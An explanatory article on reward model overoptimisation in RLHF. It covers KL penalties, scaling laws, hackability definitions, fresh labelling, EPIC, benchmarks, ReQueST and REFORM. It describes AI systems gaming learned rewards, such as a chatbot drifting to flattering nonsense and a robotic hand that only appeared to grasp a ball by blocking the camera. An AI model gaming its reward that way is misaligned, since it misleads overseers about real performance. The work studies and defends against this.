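An error on a state that the agent rarely visits does little harm at first, but training changes how often the agent visits it. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes an action more likely if it leads to high predicted reward, whether or not the prediction is right. The agent therefore comes to visit states whose predicted reward is too high more often. In the three-armed bandit this happened all at once, because the agent took the arm with the highest fitted reward. Under a KL penalty it happens gradually, and a formula gives the result exactly.

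### How a rare error becomes a common one

Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the starting policy and $\pi(a)$ its probability after training. The KL divergence between the two policies is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the trained policy is the same as the starting policy, and it grows as the trained policy concentrates on actions that the starting policy rarely took. Training maximises the average predicted reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty.

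Shifting a little probability onto action $a$ gains $\hat r(a)$ and costs $\beta\,[\log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)) + 1]$. At the best policy no such shift can help, so the gain minus the cost must be the same for every action. Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each action keeps its starting probability, multiplied by the exponential of its scaled predicted reward.

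Suppose that at the start of training, a chatbot responds to a prompt with a good answer 49.95% of the time, a dull answer 49.95% of the time, and flattering nonsense the remaining 0.1%. The true rewards are 1 for good answers, 0 for dull ones and −1 for flattering nonsense. The predictor scores good and dull answers correctly but gives flattering nonsense a reward of 3.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of nonsense | KL | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
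|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 2/3 | 3.2% | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 1/2 | 8.8% | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| 1/3 | 43.5% | 2.60 | 1.84 | 0.10 |
| 1/4 | 85.4% | 5.57 | 2.71 | −0.71 |
| 1/5 | 97.8% | 6.66 | 2.96 | −0.96 |

Weakening the penalty raises the true reward at first, because good answers replace dull ones. Weakening it further replaces the good answers with nonsense, and the true reward falls while the predicted reward keeps rising. Researchers use the term overoptimisation for training a policy on a predictor past the point where the true reward peaks.

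Making the error rarer only delays the point at which nonsense becomes as common as good answers. If nonsense starts at one in a thousand, this happens when $\beta$ falls to about 0.32, and if it starts at one in a million, when $\beta$ falls to about 0.15.

An ordinary test would hardly reveal the error. Among answers from the starting policy, predicted and true rewards correlate at 0.97, and only 0.2% of random pairs contain any nonsense. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the worst of three outputs starts with a probability of 2% and has the highest predicted reward. The predictor looks informative until training moves probability onto that output.

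*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a wrong predictor leads to a decline when its errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects. If the predictor is wrong by the same amount on every answer, its errors favour no behaviour and don't cause a decline.

Random noise is an intermediate case. If the predicted reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both have bell-curve distributions and the noise averages zero, then the expected true reward of an answer with predicted reward $x$ is

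$$\mu + (x-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var(true)}}{\mathrm{Var(true)} + \mathrm{Var(noise)}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average true reward. With equal variances, half of every predicted gain is real. The agent does worse than the predictor promises, but the true reward never falls. A decline needs something more, such as errors that get worse as the agent leaves the judged data.

### The Pong agent that didn't try to score

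A predictor can also mislead an agent by omitting something, as in the endless Pong rallies. In Pong, each side scores a point when the other misses the ball. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 simulated comparisons for this test, all from the beginning of training.

An untrained Pong agent misses most balls and rarely scores, so the early clips probably showed the predictor many more lost points than won ones. If the predictor has learned only that losing a point is bad, an endless rally gets the highest possible predicted return, while the agent's true score stays at zero. More training with the same predictor wouldn't help, because it predicts no more reward for scoring than for returning the ball.

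The rallies appeared only sometimes, and each setting had about three runs, so the experiment doesn't give a reliable failure rate.

### Better agents, worse predictors

In Pong, the comparisons stopped too early. McKinney and colleagues found a different problem when comparisons continued throughout training. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large motor forces. A program made 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips over 50 rounds, and the agent trained between rounds.

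The researchers varied only the amount of that training. The agent practised for about 20,000 steps between rounds when the total budget was 1 million timesteps, and for about 160,000 when it was 8 million. For each budget, they ran the whole procedure ten times, froze the ten predictors, and trained five new agents from scratch on each, for a total of 50 retraining runs.

The larger budget produced better original agents, as expected. But new agents trained on its predictors did worse than those trained on predictors from the smaller budget. Anyone who looked only at the original agents would have chosen the predictor that was worse for retraining.

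McKinney and colleagues suggest that the mix of clips is the cause. In the 8-million-step runs, nearly all the compared clips showed fast running, while clips from the 1-million-step runs were spread more evenly across slow, middling and fast movement. That makes sense if the well-trained agent stopped being clumsy within a few rounds, since each round had only about 40 comparisons. The predictor then learned fine distinctions between good runs but little about how to get from falling over to running. A new agent with random weights needs that information from the start, although the original agent no longer did.

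This is still a hypothesis. The difference between the datasets supports it, but testing it directly would mean putting clips of mediocre running back into the larger-budget data and retraining. The effect didn't appear in a 10 by 10 gridworld, where the agent starts in one bottom corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the other. Both the original and the new agents improved with more training and then levelled off, with the new agents doing slightly better.

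The predictors in that gridworld did worsen by one measure. After 400,000 timesteps, the measured distance between the predicted and true reward functions began to rise, but the new agents' performance showed no matching drop. McKinney and colleagues think that a small grid may make partial failure unlikely, because the original agent either finds the best policy for its predictor or explores too little to learn anything. In the "stay inside" grid, the harm came from random peaks in the predictions, which an ensemble flattened. Having too few clips of mediocre running is a different fault, and averaging several networks may not fix it, because they all lack the same information.

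### Overoptimisation curves for language models

Measuring a language model's true reward throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward predictor in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used most of these to train smaller predictors with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers to score highly on the smaller predictors and used the large predictor's scores as the true reward.

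They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases the true reward rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let $a$ and $b$ be constants fitted separately for each method. The curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

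with the starting policy's reward set to 0. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls back to the starting level at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for a thousand answers. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to a thousand answers, then tested it with 60,000, where the KL is about 10. It predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for the formula than fitting it to those results afterwards would have been.

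Gao and colleagues link the constant $a$ to ordinary noise and $b$ mainly to failures outside the training data. Larger predictors had a smaller $b$, so the true reward fell more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, predictors of every size did barely better than guessing. Making the policy five times larger hardly changed the KL at which the true reward peaked.

The "true" reward came from another predictor, so the curves don't measure human satisfaction, and anything that InstructGPT's labellers had misjudged counted as correct. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same gain.

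The 2022 work found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter predictor to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs and trained predictors with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. They then used each trained predictor to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average true reward it reached.

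This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Their theory explains why the growth is so slow. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers are relevant to any given prompt. Then no method that stays within a KL of $K$ can improve on the starting policy by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

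The comparisons can only help the agent choose among answers that people have judged, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as their number grows. With $p = 1$ and no limit on KL, the ceiling is $3.8\sigma$ for 600 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ for 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise it by only 37%.

In the main experiment, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. That difference is too small to really choose between them for the smallest predictors, though the square root did better in the tests on larger ones. The variety of prompts also increased with the number of labels, from two prompts in the smallest dataset to a thousand in the largest. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and they leave training a policy and using human labels to future work.

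Recent training runs show the same rise and fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) took its reward from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, rather than from a predictor fitted to comparisons. It trained a model on medical questions and tested it on a separate medical benchmark. The true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell over the next 360 steps while the equivalent of the training score on the same benchmark rose to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

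### A specification or a training aid?

McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward predictor trains one good agent but fails to train the next, the method that produced it hasn't learned a reward function. At most, it has learned a policy from human preferences, using the predictor as an aid. That may be enough if the policy only has to work where it was trained, since the engineer can then discard the predictor, but not if someone later wants to train a more capable agent on the same reward.

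Skalse, Howe and colleagues define reward hacking mathematically in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a predicted reward and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Switching from one of those policies to the other then raises the predicted return but lowers the true return.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the predictor rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although cleaning those two has a true reward of 2. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, it never reverses the true ranking of any two sets of rooms, so the omission looks safe.

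The predictor stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic has a predicted return of 1 and a true return of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time has a lower predicted return, 0.9, but a higher true return, 1.9, because the predictor counts only the attic while the true reward counts both rooms equally. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is allowed, a predictor is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The same result holds when the comparison is limited to policies with nearly the best predicted return.

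"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" concludes that learned rewards are "perhaps best viewed as auxiliaries to policy learning" and recommends checking the resulting policy before deployment. The paper also acknowledges that its definition of hackability may be too strict. A predictor counts as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true reward, even if no training run would find those policies or the difference in true reward is tiny. A hackable predictor may therefore work well in practice.

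*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses in its proofs. The definition applies only to predictors that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy. Such a predictor is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The chatbot predictor in the table is hackable by this definition too, because always answering with nonsense earns −1 and the starting policy earns 0.5. The Pong predictor probably isn't, if the reference is an untrained agent, since an endless rally is better than losing nearly every point.

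The looser definition seems more useful for deciding whether training did harm. But a Pong agent that never tries to score has plainly not learned the game, so passing this test doesn't make a predictor a good specification. This distinction matters in practice because developers publish language-model predictors for others to train on, and those users treat them as specifications. Malik and colleagues found that policies can turn out much worse with a predictor from a different line of models, which suggests that the practice is risky.

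### What fresh labels can and can't fix

Christiano and colleagues concluded from the Pong failure that people need to keep judging the agent while it learns. This is effective because optimisation makes the agent produce more of the outputs that the predictor overrates, so people get to judge them. If people compare 100 pairs of answers from the starting chatbot, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 200 answers is nonsense. If the pairs come from the chatbot after training with $\beta = 1/3$, about 87 of the 200 answers will be nonsense, and the next predictor can learn from the comparisons that such answers are bad.

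Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If the training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new predictor for each, the true reward becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

At a fixed total distance, going from one stage to two adds $0.69\,bd$, while going from three to four adds only $0.29\,bd$. These estimates assume that $a$ and $b$ are the same at every stage and that the stages' distances sum to the total.

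In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated labelling with small models. A predictor with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labeller, and in each of four rounds it judged the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and ended up below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained with every method.

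Training each new predictor on the labels from all rounds worked best, perhaps because each had more data. But a predictor trained on only the latest round's labels also avoided the collapse, with no more labels than the first predictor had. So how recent the labels are seems to matter as well as how many there are, although the latest-round version was run with four random seeds and most others with eight.

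Fresh labels helped much less when the policy had already overoptimised. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to the policy's answers having become so uniform that it hardly explored others. Restarting from the original model in each round was the most reliable choice, but it discards whatever the policy has learned. It also differs from the formula of Gao and colleagues, which assumes that each stage continues from the last.

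The HalfCheetah agents received fresh labels throughout training, in 50 rounds, but new agents trained with their predictors still performed badly. New labels cover the states the current agent visits, which helps that agent, but a new agent starts out visiting different states. Continued labelling therefore makes a predictor more useful as a training aid than as a lasting specification.

New labels also cannot correct a mistake that people keep making. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Skalse and colleagues describe how such a robot placed itself between the camera and the object. Anyone judging that behaviour again through the same camera would have repeated the error.

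### What the KL penalty can and can't fix

In the chatbot example, the penalty works if it is set to about 2/3. But finding that value requires the true reward, because the predicted reward keeps rising as the penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down, so adding the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

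A KL penalty is still better than no restraint. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared it with a bonus that rewarded varied answers without reference to the starting policy. Training with the KL penalty stayed stable, while training with the bonus often led to overoptimisation. But a KL limit that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. In the bonus runs, a model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimised severely at a KL that models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion had reached without an immediate collapse.

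The right limit also depends on the data. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL grow in proportion to $\log(pM)$. With $p = 1$, raising the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 would about double the limit. This rule adjusts a limit that already works, but it doesn't provide the initial one.

A model's accuracy can fall sharply even when the KL divergence is very small. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the logged KL rose only from 0.0009 to 0.007. If that figure is an average per token, as is common, the divergence over a whole answer would be much larger. The reward may not have been fitted to human judgments either, so this case is a reason not to treat a small KL as a sign of safety, but it is not a measurement of reward predictors.

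Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose the starting policy has a probability of $1/t^2$ of giving an answer whose predicted reward exceeds $t$. Raising that probability to $10/t$ adds at least about 10 to the average predicted reward. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then about 0.08 for $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.00015 for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The policy can therefore raise its predicted reward by 10 or any other amount while behaving almost exactly as before and providing no more true value.

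With light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, a small KL allows only a small gain in predicted reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if such errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Independence is a strong assumption. For example, a predictor that overrates long answers makes its largest errors on them, and long answers may also have lower true reward.

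Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward predictors, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although the larger predictor's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found only strings that the starting model would almost never write. Using the best of these strings 1% of the time would have required a KL of 13.35 and raised the average predicted reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails were therefore not an obvious problem for these two predictors, and a developer can prevent them by capping the reward. A cap would not have helped the chatbot in the table, whose highest predicted reward was only 3.

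For agents that act over many steps, the penalty may also measure the wrong thing. It usually compares the two policies' actions, but one different action can lead to a very different part of the environment. If a robot at a doorway used to turn left or right equally often and now always turns right, that change adds 0.69 to the KL, and the robot may spend the rest of the run in a room that nobody has judged. Kwa and colleagues note that *Correlated Proxies* proposes comparing how often the policies visit each state instead. This penalty would reflect the change of room, but the result about heavy tails applies to it too.

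## How can errors on unseen states be found and corrected?

A KL penalty limits how far an agent can exploit a wrong prediction but does not correct it. Engineers must first find the error, and the usual test of a reward predictor, its accuracy on held-out comparisons, is badly suited to finding errors.

### Why held-out accuracy misses them

Held-out comparisons normally come from the same source as the training data, so they usually lack the same states. Errors on rare states, like arm 3 of the earlier bandit, are almost as hard to detect as errors on missing ones. If one pair in a thousand involves a kind of state that the predictor always gets wrong, a test of 500 pairs has a 61% chance of containing no such pair.

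The answers that a language model writes during training can also differ from those in the test. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five predictors on different mixtures of answers from a public dataset and answers written by the policy they were about to train. They used another reward model in place of human judges.

| Training prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on dataset answers | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
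|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

An engineer who tested only on dataset answers would choose the predictor in the top row, which is the worst on the policy's own answers, the ones it will have to score. Compared with that predictor, the even mixture is only 0.4 points worse on dataset answers and 5.3 points better on the policy's own.

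Accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between rewards. Razin and colleagues made a perfectly accurate predictor by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order. The policy learned much more slowly from it than from the less accurate predictors, because the policy gradient is weak when all the likely answers have nearly the same reward. Across six predictors, the variance of the rewards correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts, while accuracy on dataset answers correlated at −0.51. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were so few predictors and one of them was built to make this point.

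### EPIC: comparing two reward functions directly

Relearning is a stronger test, but it takes a lot of training, and a wrong predictor can still pass it. Suppose the cleaning robot's predictor correctly ranks the dock highest but ranks the puddle above dry floor. A newly trained robot may still go straight to the dock on the usual floor, but it will sit in the puddle if someone blocks the dock.

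*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that can be computed without training a policy. EPIC is unaffected by two changes to a reward function that never alter the best policy. The first is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. The second is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Along a route, these added terms cancel except at the start and the end.

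Leaving out actions for simplicity, the calculation has three steps:

1. Remove the shaping. Replace each reward with
$$C(s,s') = R(s,s') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',S')] - \mathbb{E}[R(s,S')] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S,S')]$$
where $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently at random.
2. Rescale. Choose a set of transitions (moves from one state to another), then subtract each function's average over that set and divide by its standard deviation.
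3. Measure the difference. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two functions over the set, the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

This example uses only the right-hand column of the robot's floor, squares C, F and I, with $\gamma = 1$. The true reward is 3 for arriving at the dock (square I) and 0 otherwise. A second reward function doubles the true reward, adds 1 for each square moved towards the dock, and subtracts 1 for each square moved away.

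| Move | True reward | Second reward | True, shaping removed | Second, shaping removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to F | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| F to I | 3 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| F to C | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| I to F | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The second function's average reward is 1 for moves out of I, 2 for moves out of F and 2 overall, so the formula gives $7 + 1 - 2 - 2 = 4$ for the move from F to I. The last column is twice the one before it, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0, although the original columns look quite different.

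Suppose a predictor for the whole floor is right everywhere except on G, where it predicts 5 instead of 0. Over the moves on the two judged routes, A-B-C-F-I and A-B-E-F-I, the EPIC distance is 0. Over a set of moves that reaches all nine squares equally often, the correlation falls to 0.50 and the distance is 0.50. EPIC can detect the error on G only if the set includes moves to G.

Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness with a reward function called Mirage. In a simulated maze, it matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it pays more than the goal does. They compared it with a predictor fitted to simulated preferences:

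| | Distance over random moves | Distance over an expert's moves | Distance over a mixture | True return of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted predictor | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2. Mirage looked better than the fitted predictor when tested only on random moves or only on an expert's moves, but the policy trained on it was far worse. Its errors showed up on a mixture of both kinds of moves, because the expert's moves led around the wall and the random ones strayed from the path.

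There is also a guarantee. The true return lost by following the predictor's best policy is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\|R\|_2$ measures the size of the true reward. $K$ is large if the best policy for either reward makes some move much more often than the test set does. If a move makes up 0.1% of the set and a policy is certain to make it at some step, $K$ is at least 1,000. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance is then multiplied by at least 160,000, so the guarantee is useful only for tiny distances. If the set omits the move altogether, there is no guarantee. Checking this in advance would require knowing where the predictor's best policy goes, which is what the method was meant to avoid computing.

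Step 1 averages over jumps that the robot can't make, such as from C straight to I. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are unreliable. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of possible returns.

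EPIC also needs a true reward for comparison. Without one, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing predictors trained by different methods and trusting the largest group that give similar rewards. That seems risky, since the models in Eisenstein and colleagues' language-model ensembles all scored lists higher, even though people didn't prefer them.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

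Developers of language models mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with answers marked as better or worse. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased messages from real users, which reduces the risk that a predictor or policy was trained on them. Leading predictors scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

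A predictor's benchmark score is a good guide to how well it chooses among finished answers. When 113 predictors each picked the best of 16 answers from one language model, their scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The scores were less informative about reinforcement learning. In 17 training runs, low-scoring predictors produced worse policies, but among predictors with a suitable starting model and training prompts, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good results. One likely reason is that choosing from 16 answers moves only a short distance from the starting policy (a KL divergence of about 1.8), so the predictor mostly rates ordinary answers, whereas reinforcement learning can move much further.

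Other studies find that standard scores are poor predictors of how well trained policies perform. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 predictors. Scores on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while scores on the paper's own benchmark, CARE, explained over 60%. *R-Align* (2026) found that, for predictors that write out their reasoning, accuracy at picking the right answer only weakly predicted the trained policy's quality. A score that also checked the predictors' reasons correlated with policy quality at 0.947 on one dataset. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its scores predict policy quality better than other benchmarks do. In each paper the paper's own measure did best, so a comparison of all the measures on the same policies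 by other researchers would be stronger evidence than any one of these figures.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the weak relationship. Policy-gradient training generally makes an answer more likely only if its predicted reward is above the policy's current average. For the earlier chatbot, that average starts at 0.5. If the predictor gives nonsense 0.2 instead of its true −1, it wrongly ranks nonsense above dull answers, which lowers its accuracy, but training still makes nonsense rarer because 0.2 is below 0.5. Some errors can even help. When a mediocre answer is much more common than the best one, a policy trained on the true reward may settle on the mediocre answer for a long time, and underrating that answer avoids the delay.

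Shang and colleagues therefore proposed a score that doesn't count a wrong ranking if the worse answers are all below the policy's average. They tested it with 13 predictors and four language models, using another reward model as the true reward. The score usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

A more accurate judge can also train a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every model size tested, but the judges that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. With 4-billion-parameter models, the policy trained by the reasoning judge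 peaked at an Elo of 803 and then fell to 501, while the policy trained by the other judge peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The ratings came from a learned evaluator that matched Reddit users' votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, and a limited check with another evaluator was inconclusive.

The most direct way to test a reward predictor is to train policies with it and have people judge them. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did this on a crowdsourcing platform and used the results to choose among 12 measures of a predictor's quality. Developers use benchmarks because full training runs are too expensive to repeat for every new predictor. For now, benchmark scores seem good enough to reject a poor predictor, but not to choose between two good ones.

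### Choosing what people judge next

Gaps in a table are easy to find. If people rate single states, the program counts the ratings for each entry and asks about the entries with the fewest. On the robot's floor, these are squares D, G and H. If people compare states, the program also has to check that the comparisons connect the states. Counts don't show whether a better estimate would change the robot's behaviour, so some questions may be wasted.

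Counting doesn't work when nearly every input is new, so with a neural network the program usually relies on disagreement within an ensemble, which doesn't reveal errors that all the members share. The program also usually chooses among clips of what the agent has already done, so if the robot has never been to G, there is no clip of G to show.

### ReQueST: judging behaviour before it happens

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, solve this by making up the clips. In their method, ReQueST, the agent first explores at random with nobody judging it. The program uses this experience to learn a model of the environment that can generate starting states and predict the effects of actions. It then searches for a trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

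$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the learned model, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the behaviour more realistic. The program runs the search with four different versions of $J$:

- High uncertainty finds behaviour on which an ensemble of predictors disagrees.
- High predicted reward finds behaviour that the predictor may be overrating.
- Low predicted reward finds behaviour that the predictor considers unsafe, which real data may rarely contain.
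- Novelty finds behaviour unlike anything already labelled.

A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the program retrains the predictors and searches again. The agent acts on the predicted rewards only after this process ends. If the cleaning robot's predictor predicts a reward of 5 for G, the search for high reward should produce a clip of the robot driving into the wall at G. The person marks it neutral, which corrects the error before the robot goes there.

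Reddy and colleagues tested this on a navigation task in which the agent trained near the goal but later started near a trap. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that could only label real behaviour from the training environment didn't learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game with images as input.

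The researchers designed the navigation task so that ordinary exploration would rarely reach the trap, which makes the result less surprising. A simpler method that labelled random samples from the learned model also did well on this task but needed more labels, so much of the benefit came from being able to show unvisited states at all. Each method was run with three random seeds. All the labels came from programs with access to the true reward, so the experiments didn't test whether people can judge the generated clips reliably.

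ReQueST can't find an error in a state that its model of the environment can't generate. In a test with handwritten digits, Reddy and colleagues trained the generating model on all ten digits, although the predictor's training environment contained only 5 to 9 and the final test only 0 to 4. A robot's designers would need a source of that broader experience, and random exploration can be dangerous. The best $\lambda$ also varied between tasks. Navigation required unrealistic clips, while car racing worked best when every clip followed the learned model.

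### REFORM: searching for misjudged answers

For written answers, a language model can generate new cases without a model of any physical environment. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use one to search for answers that a predictor misjudges. Their method, REFORM, has four steps:

1. Select the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work suggests have the most influence on the predictor.
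2. For each pair, write a good answer that scores badly. A language model trained on the human preferences proposes its five likeliest next tokens, and the program favours the one that gives the lowest predicted reward, with an extra term meant to keep the text fluent. To get a bad answer that scores well, the program uses a model trained on reversed preferences and favours high predicted reward.
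3. Keep a new good answer only if it scores below the original bad one, and a new bad answer only if it scores above the original good one.
4. Add these pairs to the training data with the ranking corrected, and train a new predictor from scratch.

In one example, a user asks how to attack a bank's computers. Both answers in the original data help with the attack, and they score 3.3 and 2.1. The search produced a refusal that has misspellings and erratic capital letters and scores −1.2.

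REFORM added about 10% to each of two datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs before | Pairs after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful-Harmless | 42,537 | 46,790 | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 | 68.8% | 67.0% |

The accuracy figures come from 512 ordinary test pairs, so the small drops could be chance. The researchers also tested the predictors on answers they had altered by adding length, repeating or misspelling harmful words, or using capitals. On average, these changes reduced the new predictors' accuracy less than the old ones', though the new ones did slightly worse with capitals. Policies trained with the new predictor were about as fluent as before and somewhat less harmful, as judged by Google's Gemini.

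Training from scratch was important. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead continued training the old BeaverTails predictor on only the new pairs, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing, because the corrections had overwritten much of what it had learned.

No person checked the new answers. REFORM assumes that a model trained on good answers writes good ones, and Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini and GPT-4 to test how often this held. They suggest that people could judge the new pairs in a further round, which would make the labels more trustworthy. They also don't claim that REFORM finds every failure. Its search considers only five candidate tokens at each step, so it can't reach most unusual answers, though a policy in reinforcement learning might. Allowing ten or more candidates found more of the overrated bad answers but made the text less readable.

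### Errors that the judges share

None of these methods corrects a mistake that most judges make. If most people prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, a held-out test counts a predictor as correct when it ranks the false answer higher. ReQueST might show people such a case, but they would approve the false answer again. In REFORM, a model trained on the same preferences would tend to write confident falsehoods as its "good" answers.

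Finding this kind of error requires evidence that doesn't depend on the judges' impressions. In the precise-instructions part of RewardBench 2, programs check whether an answer obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter "u". The best overall predictor at publication chose the right answer only 66.3% of the time on this part, although it scored above 96% on safety and on staying on topic. Such programs can't check whether an answer is wise or kind. When a program can't check an answer, the best available remedy is to give judges more information, such as a search engine for a factual claim or a second camera for the robotic hand that only seemed to grasp the ball.
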